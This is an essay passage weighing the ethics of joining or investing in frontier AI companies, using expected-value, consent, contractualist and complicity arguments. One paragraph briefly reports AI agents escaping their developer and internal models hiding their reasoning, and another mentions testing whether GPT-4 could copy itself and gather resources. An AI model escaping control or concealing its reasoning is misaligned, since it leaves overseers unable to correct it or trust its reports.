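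Bostrom replied that launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, but that calling 97% an acceptable level of risk would be highly misleading. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. His reply is consistent with his paper, which says that the analysis by itself supports no particular policy. So an engineer can't cite the 97% as a risk that humanity ought to take.

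Averages also don't show how people alive today would disagree about when to launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that the best date moves earlier if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off. That assumes they would get the treatments. If only a tenth of people received the longer life and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and the simple threshold would fall to 77%. But the other nine-tenths would gain nothing, so any risk would be too high for them.

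### Founders who want AI sooner

Some people who run AI start-ups argue for developing AI faster, mostly for the sake of people alive today. One of these companies, Mechanize, wants to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the hostile reaction when Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, announced the company.

Another of its founders, Matthew Barnett, has given the fullest defence, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He expects faster AI to bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in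 that decade. That is 7.6% of the population, still far more than the 1% that the lower risk would save in expectation. On the total view, with a future of a billion years, the benefit of the same ten-year delay would be a million times the loss.

Barnett rejects that calculation because he thinks nobody can predict effects over such long periods. Experts still disagree about what housing policies will do over 20 or 30 years. He also thinks the argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies to an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but not to AI, because AI systems that killed humanity might build their own civilisation and settle the stars. In that case he would count the loss as 8 billion lives and weigh it against the billions of lives that AI could save.

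This reply works only if a civilisation of AI systems would be almost exactly as valuable as ours. Even if it would be worth 99% as much, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of replacement would save a ten-thousandth of the future's value, which is still worth a delay of 100,000 years. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that machine minds can't have moral value. He may be right, but machine minds with moral value could still build a much worse world than ours, or a better one. Neither he nor his opponents has much evidence about which is more likely.

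He also thinks the probability that AI directly causes extinction is very low, and that delay would hardly reduce it, because technologies such as planes and anaesthesia became safer through use. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the best-known argument for near-certain extinction, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, for relying on parables and an analogy with evolution instead of evidence from real systems. They also argue that the bad behaviour it cites is rare and human-like, and that AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, giving developers time to correct mistakes.

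Events in 2026, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents and the reports of internal models that hid their reasoning, have given the other side more evidence. Companies did detect these problems, which fits the founders' idea of learning from mistakes, but that idea also requires that people survive every serious mistake.

The company's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), also argue in *The future of AI is already written* that AI able to replace all workers will come whatever anyone does. They point to inventions that several people made independently. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The founders accept that countries have held back human cloning, but think this is because cloning offers no quick economic or military advantage. They conclude that people can only choose whether to hasten full automation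 or wait for others to do it, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs. Drago, who also runs a start-up, rejects this in *Technocalvinism*. He thinks people can still choose which kinds of technology to develop first.

If the founders are right that others would soon do the same work, their company adds little to the danger but also does little to make the cures arrive sooner.

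### What one employee can change

Bostrom's models are for someone deciding on behalf of the whole world, and he stresses that nobody has that much control over timing. An employee's work only slightly changes when superintelligence is launched and how risky the launch is, so they need to know how much added risk would cancel the benefit of launching a given amount of time sooner.

Suppose a successful launch would end nearly all deaths. On a person-affecting view, launching a day earlier saves about 170,000 people, and an added extinction risk of one in 48,000 cancels that benefit. On the total view, if the future would last a billion years and AI is the only danger, the added risk that cancels the benefit is millions of times smaller.

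| Time saved | Break-even risk, counting people alive now | Break-even risk on the total view |
|---|---:|---:|
| One hour | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 8.8 trillion |
| One day | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 365 billion |
| One month | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 12 billion |
| One year | 1 in 132 | 1 in 1 billion |

If an engineer's work brought success forward by one hour, it would save about 7,000 people, nearly eight times as many as a $5 million donation of mosquito nets. That is also far more than the 820 expected deaths from an added risk of one in ten million. For someone who counts only people alive today, the hour gained is a better argument for capabilities work than the donation is. On the total view, the same job would do almost 900,000 times as much harm as good.

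But hurrying also adds risk by leaving less time for safety research. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, or two percentage points. An hour of research then cuts the risk by about one in 440,000, more than twice the break-even risk for an hour. Launching an hour earlier would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, even counting only people alive today. If the risk were 2%, an hour of research would cut it by a tenth as much, and hurrying would save lives on balance. The overall risk hardly affected the earlier calculations, but it is crucial here because it determines how much risk an hour of research can remove.

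The advice "swift to harbor" supports preparing for the pause, for example by designing tests that could justify stopping a launch, more than it supports capabilities work that only makes the system arrive sooner. In Bostrom's models, speeding up at first helps because the same decision-maker can pause later and use the time well. An employee can help speed up development but has little say over the pause. If their work helps a company catch up with the leader, it may even shorten the pause, because the leader can't stop for as long without losing its lead.

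Replaceability reduces the engineer's effect on both the time saved and the risk. If the next candidate is 90% as productive and would otherwise work outside AI, the engineer saves six minutes instead of an hour, and the expected deaths fall from 820 to 82. Bostrom mentions that some people may want AI sooner for profit, glory or influence. His models leave those gains out, so an employee who counts them needs a separate argument.

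### When tiny probabilities take over

On the total view, the number of future lives at stake can be so large that ordinary benefits become negligible in comparison. If 10^23 lives are at stake, a safety job that lowers the risk by one in ten million saves 10^16 lives in expectation, far more than the 909 saved by the engineer's gift. Even lowering the risk by one in 10^18 would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Someone who follows this calculation would give up any ordinary good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, which philosophers call fanaticism.

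Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A decade ago, Häggström already dreaded the thought of politicians taking that literally. The same reasoning can apply on a person-affecting view. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that even a 1% chance of living to enjoy the resources of the stars might be worth an astronomical amount to people alive today, if more resources kept making their lives better.

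The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that refusing such gambles leads to worse problems. Suppose that, whatever your chance of saving some number of people, you would accept a chance 1% smaller if it saved enough additional people. If you start with saving one person for certain and make that trade 1,604 times, you end up with a less than one in ten million chance of saving an immense number. If your preferences are consistent, you must prefer that chance to saving one person for certain. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, though each looks reasonable, or give up consistency.

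One way to reject this argument is to cap the total value that counts, so that extra lives matter less the more good lives there already are. Wilkinson points out that your choice could then depend on how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, which you can't affect. Another way is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but then a tiny difference in probability can decide whether a vast benefit counts at all.

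Wilkinson's argument is about what to prefer when the probabilities are known, but nobody knows them for a career in AI. With 10^23 lives at stake, an error of one in a quadrillion in δ changes the expected value by 100 million lives, so the option with the most optimistic estimate will nearly always look best, which is the optimizer's curse at its worst. Fanaticism also doesn't help justify taking a capabilities job, since the same number of lives multiplies the harm if the job raises the risk.

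The problem is much smaller when only people alive today count. An added risk of one in ten million is small, but it amounts to 820 expected deaths, and safety regulators routinely deal with figures like that. An engineer who rejects fanaticism may therefore still have to take the added risk seriously.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Expected value treats a 50% chance of saving 100 people as equal to saving 50 for certain. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2013), in *Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational person may prefer the certain 50 because they care more about how things go if they go badly. For a gamble with two outcomes, her rule gives a value of:

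worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight the person gives that outcome (this r is unrelated to the rate of safety progress). For a cautious person, r(p) is less than p. For example, if r(p) is p², a 50% chance of saving 100 people is worth as much as saving 25 for certain.

With this weighting, Bostrom's simplest inequality becomes (1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40, and the threshold falls from 97% to 83%. It is still very high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

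The effect on an employee's decision is larger. If a job's other benefits depend on the world surviving, squaring the probabilities halves the break-even risk, whatever the overall risk is. For a job that does other good equal to saving 100 lives, the break-even risk falls from about one in 82 million to about one in 164 million. For the same reason, the value of safety work doubles relative to ordinary benefits.

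Buchak's rule doesn't get rid of fanaticism. It treats a one in ten million chance as if it were one in 100 trillion, but a large enough prize would still outweigh any certain good. The rule's advice also depends on which outcome is worst. Richard Pettigrew (2022) pointed out in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* that if the worst outcome is a long future full of suffering, a sufficiently cautious person who cares about total well-being might prefer extinction. That would reverse the advice about safety work. This possibility matters less to someone who counts only people alive today, though those people could also suffer a fate worse than death.

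People differ in how cautious they are, and an employee's choice imposes risk on all of them. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that someone choosing for another person whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. An engineer who would accept a high risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years of life should therefore weigh the risk more cautiously when it falls on strangers.

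## Whether a favourable expected value is enough

Suppose the engineer gives away the whole $5 million, so that the job saves 909 lives and causes 820 expected deaths. Anyone who judges choices only by their consequences should approve, as long as no better job is available. Others could still object that the people endangered never agreed to the risk, that the engineer would share the blame for what the company does, or that the work would betray the engineer's own convictions.

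### Nobody asked the people at risk

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge while carrying a passenger and two of the passenger's close relatives. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. A new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill billions of people, and nobody knows how likely that is. Altman had also asked few or none of the people he might be endangering, whereas the driver asked his passengers first. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver has.

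The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, is a precedent for a small group accepting what they believed was some chance of ending the world, without giving anyone else a say. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely. Three of them looked into it more closely and agreed, but their report ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The report dates from 1946, so the people who approved the test had probably not read that sentence, although Häggström writes as if the test went ahead despite this advice.

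Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and released it even though the report said that fully understanding these risks would take more research.

A patient can refuse a medical treatment, but if everyone could refuse a technology that affects the whole world, a single objector could stop almost any large project. Anyone without that right would face risks they had not accepted. Häggström therefore thinks individual consent is the wrong standard for AI and asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks going ahead without this would be an injustice even if nothing went wrong, because AI would still transform everyone's work and way of life. National elections would only partly solve the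 problem. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US election would exclude most of the people at risk.

### The risks of ordinary life

People constantly put one another at risk without asking. Morgan-Knapp (2015) points out in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* that even driving to a café carries a tiny chance of killing someone. If it were always wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their consent, hardly anything people do would be permissible.

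The engineer's job adds very little to any one person's risk of death. It adds a one-time chance of about one in ten million, the same risk a healthy 20-year-old faces in any 75 minutes of ordinary life. Morgan-Knapp discusses pollution that gives each of a million people a one in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, which makes two expected deaths. The engineer's job adds only a twentieth of that risk to each person, but it affects 8,200 times as many people, so it causes 410 times as many expected deaths.

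Driving also differs from building AI because its risks and benefits are mutual. Drivers endanger each other, and nearly all of them gain from being allowed to drive, but AI staff endanger billions of people who pose no similar danger to them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses mutual benefit to decide when people may override someone's right not to face a risk. In the version that Morgan-Knapp quotes, the risk must belong to a social practice that keeps trying to be just, that works to the exposed person's advantage, and that the person accepts by using its benefits. The person must also have as much influence over the risk as everyone similarly exposed could have.

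Frontier AI would probably fail this test. Some people never use AI, so they haven't accepted it through use, and an Anthropic researcher has far more influence over the danger than a farmer in Bolivia. But modern transport might fail too. Morgan-Knapp gives the example of the Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern technology. They gain nothing from passenger flights, though a plane could still fall on them. A rule that forbids air travel for their sake is too strict.

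Small risks also add up when many people take them or when one company takes them repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes extinction, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each one carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to die out by the 35th release.

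A low estimate from experts doesn't oblige everyone else to accept a risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, yet he would refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger, because with his life at stake the possibility of a mistake matters. He adds that for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. An engineer may be confident that a job adds only one in ten million to the risk of catastrophe, but a stranger has no way to check this and doesn't share the engineer's reward.

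### Judging by prospects and by outcomes

Contractualists believe that an act is permissible only if one can justify it to everyone it affects. They don't let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a severe harm to one, so they would save one person's life rather than spare any number of others a headache. They disagree about what to do when nobody yet knows who will suffer the harm.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the disagreement with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine then has an expected value of 8 for each child, and the second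 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99.

The riskier vaccine gives every child better prospects, so a contractualist who judges by prospects (the *ex ante* approach) can justify it to each of them in advance. But about 1,000 children will die so that others can avoid a paralysed leg, and no child given the safer vaccine would have such a strong complaint. A contractualist who judges by outcomes (the *ex post* approach) therefore forbids the riskier vaccine. The approaches differ because, *ex ante*, a one in 1,000 chance of death counts for only a thousandth as much as a death, whereas *ex post* each child's death counts in full.

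Building superintelligence could resemble using the riskier vaccine. If success would give everyone a much longer life, building it might improve the average person's prospects despite a considerable risk of extinction, as it does in Bostrom's models. A contractualist who considers only each person's prospects might then permit it, provided everyone shared the benefits.

Judging AI by outcomes is harder than judging the vaccine that way. If all the children get the riskier vaccine, some will almost certainly die, but a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone has a 90% chance of killing nobody. A contractualist who ignores that 90% chance would also have to forbid driving to the café, while one who counts it is partly judging by prospects. If AI is delayed, people who die of diseases it would have cured could also complain.

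Judged by each person's prospects, the engineer's job does worse than AI as a whole might. Suppose the $5 million buys mosquito nets for half a million children. Each child's chance of survival rises by about one in 550, which easily outweighs the extra one in ten million chance of death. Everyone else bears the extra risk without getting a net. The job therefore makes the prospects of more than 99.9% of people slightly worse, even though it prevents more deaths than it causes in expectation.

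When an activity makes some people worse off in expectation, Morgan-Knapp would require those who impose the risk to make it safer or share more of the benefits until nobody expects to lose, rather than always banning it. For example, a tax on air travel could pay for schools or medical care for the Amish. The engineer can't compensate everyone this way. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, $5 million is about 0.06 cents each, while the added risk costs each person one cent even if a life is valued at only $100,000.

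Anthropic could afford much more. At the offer price, the whole company was worth about $183 for each person alive. That would compensate people for an added risk of death of about 1 in 550 if each life is valued at $100,000, or about 1 in 55,000 at $10 million. The company's products may also benefit many of these people, but it would have to deliver those benefits before any catastrophe. Morgan-Knapp also suggests insurance funds that pay victims afterwards, which could work for harms such as a polluted well but not for extinction.

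Rüger objects that judging by prospects can make too much depend on what people don't know. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. The villain will either shoot the hostage in the ordinary box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with injuries that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save her.

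If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box, compared with 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others. Judging by prospects now favours killing the person in the ordinary box, although the only change is that nobody can see who it is. Rüger finds this hard to accept. Extinction would kill everyone, so there would be no unlucky minority. But his objection would apply to an AI disaster that killed one country's people and spared the rest, especially if a company could have found out beforehand who was most at risk and chose not to.

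### A wider margin

A developer who can't get everyone's consent could at least insist that the benefits far outweigh the harms. William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. While the company was drafting its rules for dangerous models, he and several colleagues wanted it to promise not to release the most dangerous ones until it had reduced the risk. A senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine ever wanting to release one. OpenAI made the promise, but the question led Saunders to write down principles for such decisions.

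One of them is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the result will be good overall. He wrote that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but that benefits ten times as large might be, if the person was confident they had not made a tenfold error. The engineer's ratio is only 1.1. For the same gift to bring the ratio to ten, the job could add no more than one in 90 million to the risk. Todd and MacAskill's threshold of 100 for doubtful cases is even stricter.

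One critic replied that a tenfold margin might stop honest and responsible developers from ever acting. Saunders then said he didn't endorse that margin for percentage points of extinction risk. He suggested requiring a 95% chance that the decision does more good than harm, allowing for the decision-maker's possible bias. If the good and bad effects would be equally large, a 95% chance of doing good makes the expected benefit 19 times the expected harm, while a 75% chance makes it only three times as large.

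An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities thinks the work reduces the risk of extinction overall, but puts the chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%. The work could still be a good bet in expected value, but the employee's confidence falls well short of Saunders's 95%.

Whether a job's benefit exceeds its harm by a wide margin can depend on whether replaceability counts. In the earlier example of a safety project that also sped up AI, the project's benefit was 1.5 times its harm, but 10.5 times when counting only effects that would not have happened without the researcher. The researcher passes the tenfold test only by leaving out harm that would have happened anyway. The critic of Saunders's margin thought this kind of rule should be applied to each act by itself. If three people shoot a man at the same moment, each is responsible for much of the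 harm, even though the other two would have killed him.

### What makes someone complicit

An engineer might answer that the company is imposing the risk and would do so without them. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) sets out how far people share the blame for wrongs that others commit. Their 2017 summary of the same title defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that causes it or could help to cause it. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, and each is fully responsible for the result. Overlooking or pardoning a wrong without affecting it falls short of complicity.

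These definitions of complicity apply only if the company is doing something wrong. If it lowers the total risk and people can't validly complain that they didn't consent, its staff have nothing to be complicit in. But someone who agrees with Carlsmith that no private company should impose such a risk has reason to ask whether they are complicit, even if they think Anthropic does more good than harm.

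*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, writes their measure of blame as:

blame = R × B × C + R × S

R is the person's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew they were contributing to a wrong. B is how bad the wrong is, C is the size of the contribution, and S is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The contribution counts for more if it is important to the result, close to it in the chain of causes, repeated, or hard to undo.

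A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but isn't to blame, because R (responsibility) is zero. An AI researcher who could easily get another good job can't use the same excuse. Disapproving of the company's aims doesn't remove all the blame either. It makes S (shared purpose) zero but leaves R × B × C, which is responsibility multiplied by the badness of the wrong and the size of the contribution to it.

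The risk exists whether or not one joins, which lowers C but doesn't necessarily make it zero. A contribution can count even if the wrong could also happen without it. Lepora and Goodin would call the sniper who kills a target essential to the murder, and a back-up sniper potentially essential, because the first might have missed. An engineer whose work a colleague could have done is in a similar position. If the next candidate would have taken the job, the engineer adds less harm but is still a participant.

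### The safety researcher, the capabilities researcher and the shareholder

A capabilities researcher who wants to build the next model and helps plan it is probably more than complicit if building it is wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats every member of a gang of bank robbers, including the lookout and the driver, as jointly committing the robbery. It also distinguishes a researcher whose better face recognition method contributes to later abuses from consultants who join in an oppressive government's wrong by adapting a system for it. A researcher training a frontier model is closer to the consultants, because the model itself creates the danger. A junior engineer who just follows the plan is closer to an accomplice.

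Lepora and Goodin say that when 5,000 people jointly commit a wrong, each of them is fully responsible for it. Blame of this kind therefore doesn't shrink as the company grows.

How much the safety researcher contributes to the wrong depends on what the company does with the research. Work that makes catastrophe less likely and doesn't help the company go faster hardly contributes at all. But if the company won't release a model until a safety team approves it, the team's approval is essential to the release. A tester who approves a model they think is too dangerous may then contribute more than an engineer who wrote a small part of its code. Good intentions lower the researcher's S but not their C.

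The best defence for this researcher is that complicity can be the lesser evil. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong may be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. An aid agency, for example, might have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. They think the agency should admit that it is contributing to a wrong, rather than claim that its good intentions make this harmless. A safety researcher could take the same view of a job that helps the company but reduces the danger by more than that help increases it. The "only way" condition matters because many safety researchers could do similar work at a nonprofit or a government institute.

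A passive shareholder contributes much less. The nearest comparison is with people who buy sweatshop clothes, whom Lawford-Smith discusses in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* One purchase usually changes nothing, but occasionally one prompts a shop to order another batch. If one purchase in 100 does this, someone who buys 100 shirts should expect to have contributed once. Buying new shares from an AI company likewise has some chance of helping it build more, whereas buying existing shares gives it no money.

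Lawford-Smith also argues that consumers may condone or overlook an injustice by buying from those who commit it, unless they have another good reason to buy. A shareholder might likewise condone or overlook a company's conduct without causing any harm, and could avoid doing so by openly opposing it. Shareholders who read the warning in Anthropic's prospectus would have a weak claim to ignorance.

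The philosopher Christopher Kutz offers a stricter test, under which people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, regardless of how much difference they make. Lawford-Smith doubts that this covers ordinary shoppers, because they don't intend to join in what manufacturers do. The test fits shareholders better, since they own part of the company and usually want its plans to succeed. But an index fund investor who has never looked at the fund's holdings hardly intends to take part in what AI companies do.

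A shareholder who isn't complicit may still owe something for profiting from a wrong. Lawford-Smith describes a proposal by the philosopher Avia Pasternak that people who knowingly seek to benefit from a wrong may owe the victims more than they gained. For an AI investor, giving away the profits might then be the least they owe, rather than a generous act that makes the investment acceptable.

### The comparison with tobacco

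The Anthropic employee who gave the 25% figure also argued that working at an AI company takes a smaller failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though AI could do far more harm. The employee thinks most people at AI companies either have a vague story about doing good or are sincerely trying to, and don't believe their work does the harm that critics attribute to it.

A critic called this special pleading, arguing that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The critic said AI workers feel morally better only because society has condemned tobacco for decades and hasn't yet condemned AI. Another critic said people can be responsible for harms they didn't know about. For example, someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still owes its customers something. The employee partly agreed, accepting that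 people at major AI companies could reasonably be accused of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious moral failing.

The AI industry could match tobacco in expected deaths even if the risk of extinction were low. If the industry raised that risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would cause 8.2 million expected deaths, about as many as tobacco causes in a year. But tobacco certainly kills people, while AI may kill nobody and could save many lives. AI may be worse than tobacco on consent, because smokers choose to smoke, although addiction makes that choice less free and second-hand smoke harms people who never made it.

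The employee's defence works best for people who honestly think the danger is negligible. It can't excuse those who agree with Hubinger that AI could kill everyone, because they know about the danger. They have to argue that their work reduces it or does enough other good. This employee does argue that, which is a claim about consequences as well as character, and good character won't have protected anyone if the claim is wrong. If it is right, the comparison with tobacco fails, since few people join tobacco companies to reduce smoking.

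### George and the weapons job

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that adding up consequences leaves out something about a person's relation to their own actions. His *Against Utilitarianism* describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate who is struggling to find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

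Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, implies that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams was more interested in how obvious this answer looks to a utilitarian than in proving it wrong. For a utilitarian, only the results count, whether George advances the research himself or lets his rival do it. Williams thought this left no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connected that idea with integrity, the fit between a person's actions and their deepest commitments.

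A utilitarian can reply that George's distress at doing the work counts, but that many people's lives outweigh it. Stating the utilitarian's case, Williams calls refusing on that account "self-indulgent squeamishness". He answers that the utilitarian is just asking George to look at his feelings from a utilitarian point of view. If George believes he is right to oppose chemical weapons, his reluctance isn't only an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's interests.

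The case resembles that of an engineer who opposes the race to superintelligence but is offered a job working on it. Suppose the engineer's work would cause 820 expected deaths, while a more eager rival's work in the same job would cause 1,000. Taking the job would then save 180 lives in expectation. Williams gives the engineer a reason to see the 820 deaths differently from the 1,000, because they would result from the engineer's own work. The best utilitarian reply is that the 180 people who would live if the engineer took the job would gain nothing from the engineer's integrity.

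Many engineers lack George's excuse. His family needs the money, while someone with an offer from Anthropic can usually earn a good living elsewhere. George would also slow the research by working less eagerly than his rival. An engineer who is better at the job than the next candidate would instead speed up the company's work, so even the utilitarian argument may favour refusing, unless the engineer's donations or influence are large enough.

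Integrity won't lead everyone to refuse such a job. Someone most deeply committed to preventing a catastrophe might betray that commitment by turning down the job where they could do most to prevent it. Carlsmith could make this argument about his own decision. It would be a harder argument to make for someone who had publicly called for a halt to AI development and then took a job training larger models.

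Williams also accepted that high enough stakes can outweigh a person's commitments. In his other well-known case, Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. If Jim kills one of them, the captain will free the rest. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. Jim would save nineteen lives for certain by killing someone who would otherwise die, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

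The engineer who plans to donate $5 million can't point to anything like this. The surplus is 89 lives out of more than 800 on each side, it rests on guesses about the risk, and the people in danger haven't asked for the bargain. Higher stakes don't strengthen the engineer's case, because they also multiply the job's harm. A safety researcher with good evidence that a job lowers the risk has a much better claim to be in Jim's position, because the research protects the same people the company endangers.

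## How pay affects judgement, and when to leave

The engineer who estimated that a job would save 909 lives and cause 820 deaths was hoping for a particular answer. If the true risk is twice as large as the engineer thinks, the job would cause 1,640 deaths, and the net gain of 89 lives would become a net loss of 731. People can make an error that large without lying. In experiments, people who wanted different answers have reached estimates about a factor of two apart after reading the same documents.

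### Experiments on self-serving judgement

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments in which volunteers negotiated a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. In each pair, one volunteer played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case. Before negotiating, each guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and was rewarded for accuracy. The judge had awarded $30,560. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'.

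One version of the experiment tested when the bias arises. As Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some volunteers learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The researchers expected less bias in the second group, because it is easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to change a fair estimate already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Someone who studies the danger of AI before receiving a job offer is therefore in a better position than someone who only looks into it afterwards. Carlsmith counted himself lucky to have formed and published many of his main views before he joined Anthropic.

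Telling people about the bias did not help. Volunteers who heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune. Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In that experiment, with 49 pairs of business students, the average gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The students may partly have been giving the researchers what they seemed to want, but the exercise takes only a few minutes and anyone can do it.

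Experience doesn't seem to protect people much against self-serving judgement. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, note that earlier research had found both lawyers and law students prone to it when they represent one side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors had reason to be on their guard, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The consent form they signed was also titled "Auditor independence and bias".

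In a second experiment, groups of four played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and negotiated the sale of a company. Each agent also gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to a panel of experts' figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $130,000, but their estimates were about $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

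Some agents earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped for more business from their client. These differences had no significant effect on their private estimates, and even the agents on a fixed fee favoured their own side. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who argue a case for pay can tell themselves they did it for the money and leave their beliefs unchanged, while people who argue it out of loyalty may come to believe it.

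Equity may still bias employees' judgement. The agents on commission earned only 50 cents for each $1 million by which the price moved in their side's favour, and there were only 56 agents across all the conditions. By contrast, at Anthropic's offer price, a 5% fall in the shares costs the average employee about $2.2 million on paper. The experiments do show that people can be badly biased with no money at stake, and that they notice only a small part of their own bias. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, an account they call "moral seduction".

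### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

A conflict of interest arises when someone stands to gain or lose personally from a judgement that is meant to serve others. In the comments under Carlsmith's 2025 essay, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. His job was to help decide how Claude should behave, and he might one day conclude that further training or release was unsafe. The reader thought someone in that position should make sure they would not lose huge sums by saying so.

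Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and described two ways it could do harm. Equity can bias people's beliefs, for example about the results of a safety test. It can also give them a reason to act badly even when their beliefs are accurate, because the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best for the world. He thought both problems applied especially to the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. Refusing shares would help a great deal, though someone who depends on a cash salary may also be reluctant to annoy their employer.

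He accepted the equity for now, both to benefit his family and to donate, but planned to keep thinking about it as he learned the job. He might give up the shares if his role or the wider situation changed. The weakness of this plan is that he has to judge when his own conflict of interest has become serious. By then he may hold more shares and have spent longer among colleagues who kept theirs.

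Drake Thomas, the employee who had described Anthropic's donation match, defended taking equity more firmly. Thomas, who had joined the team that does the main training of Anthropic's models, said that owning shares had little effect on their own decisions, though other people might be different. Thomas could not remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Thomas also said that colleagues' pledged shares would fund many of the causes Thomas cared about, which already gave Thomas 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, so their own equity added almost nothing.

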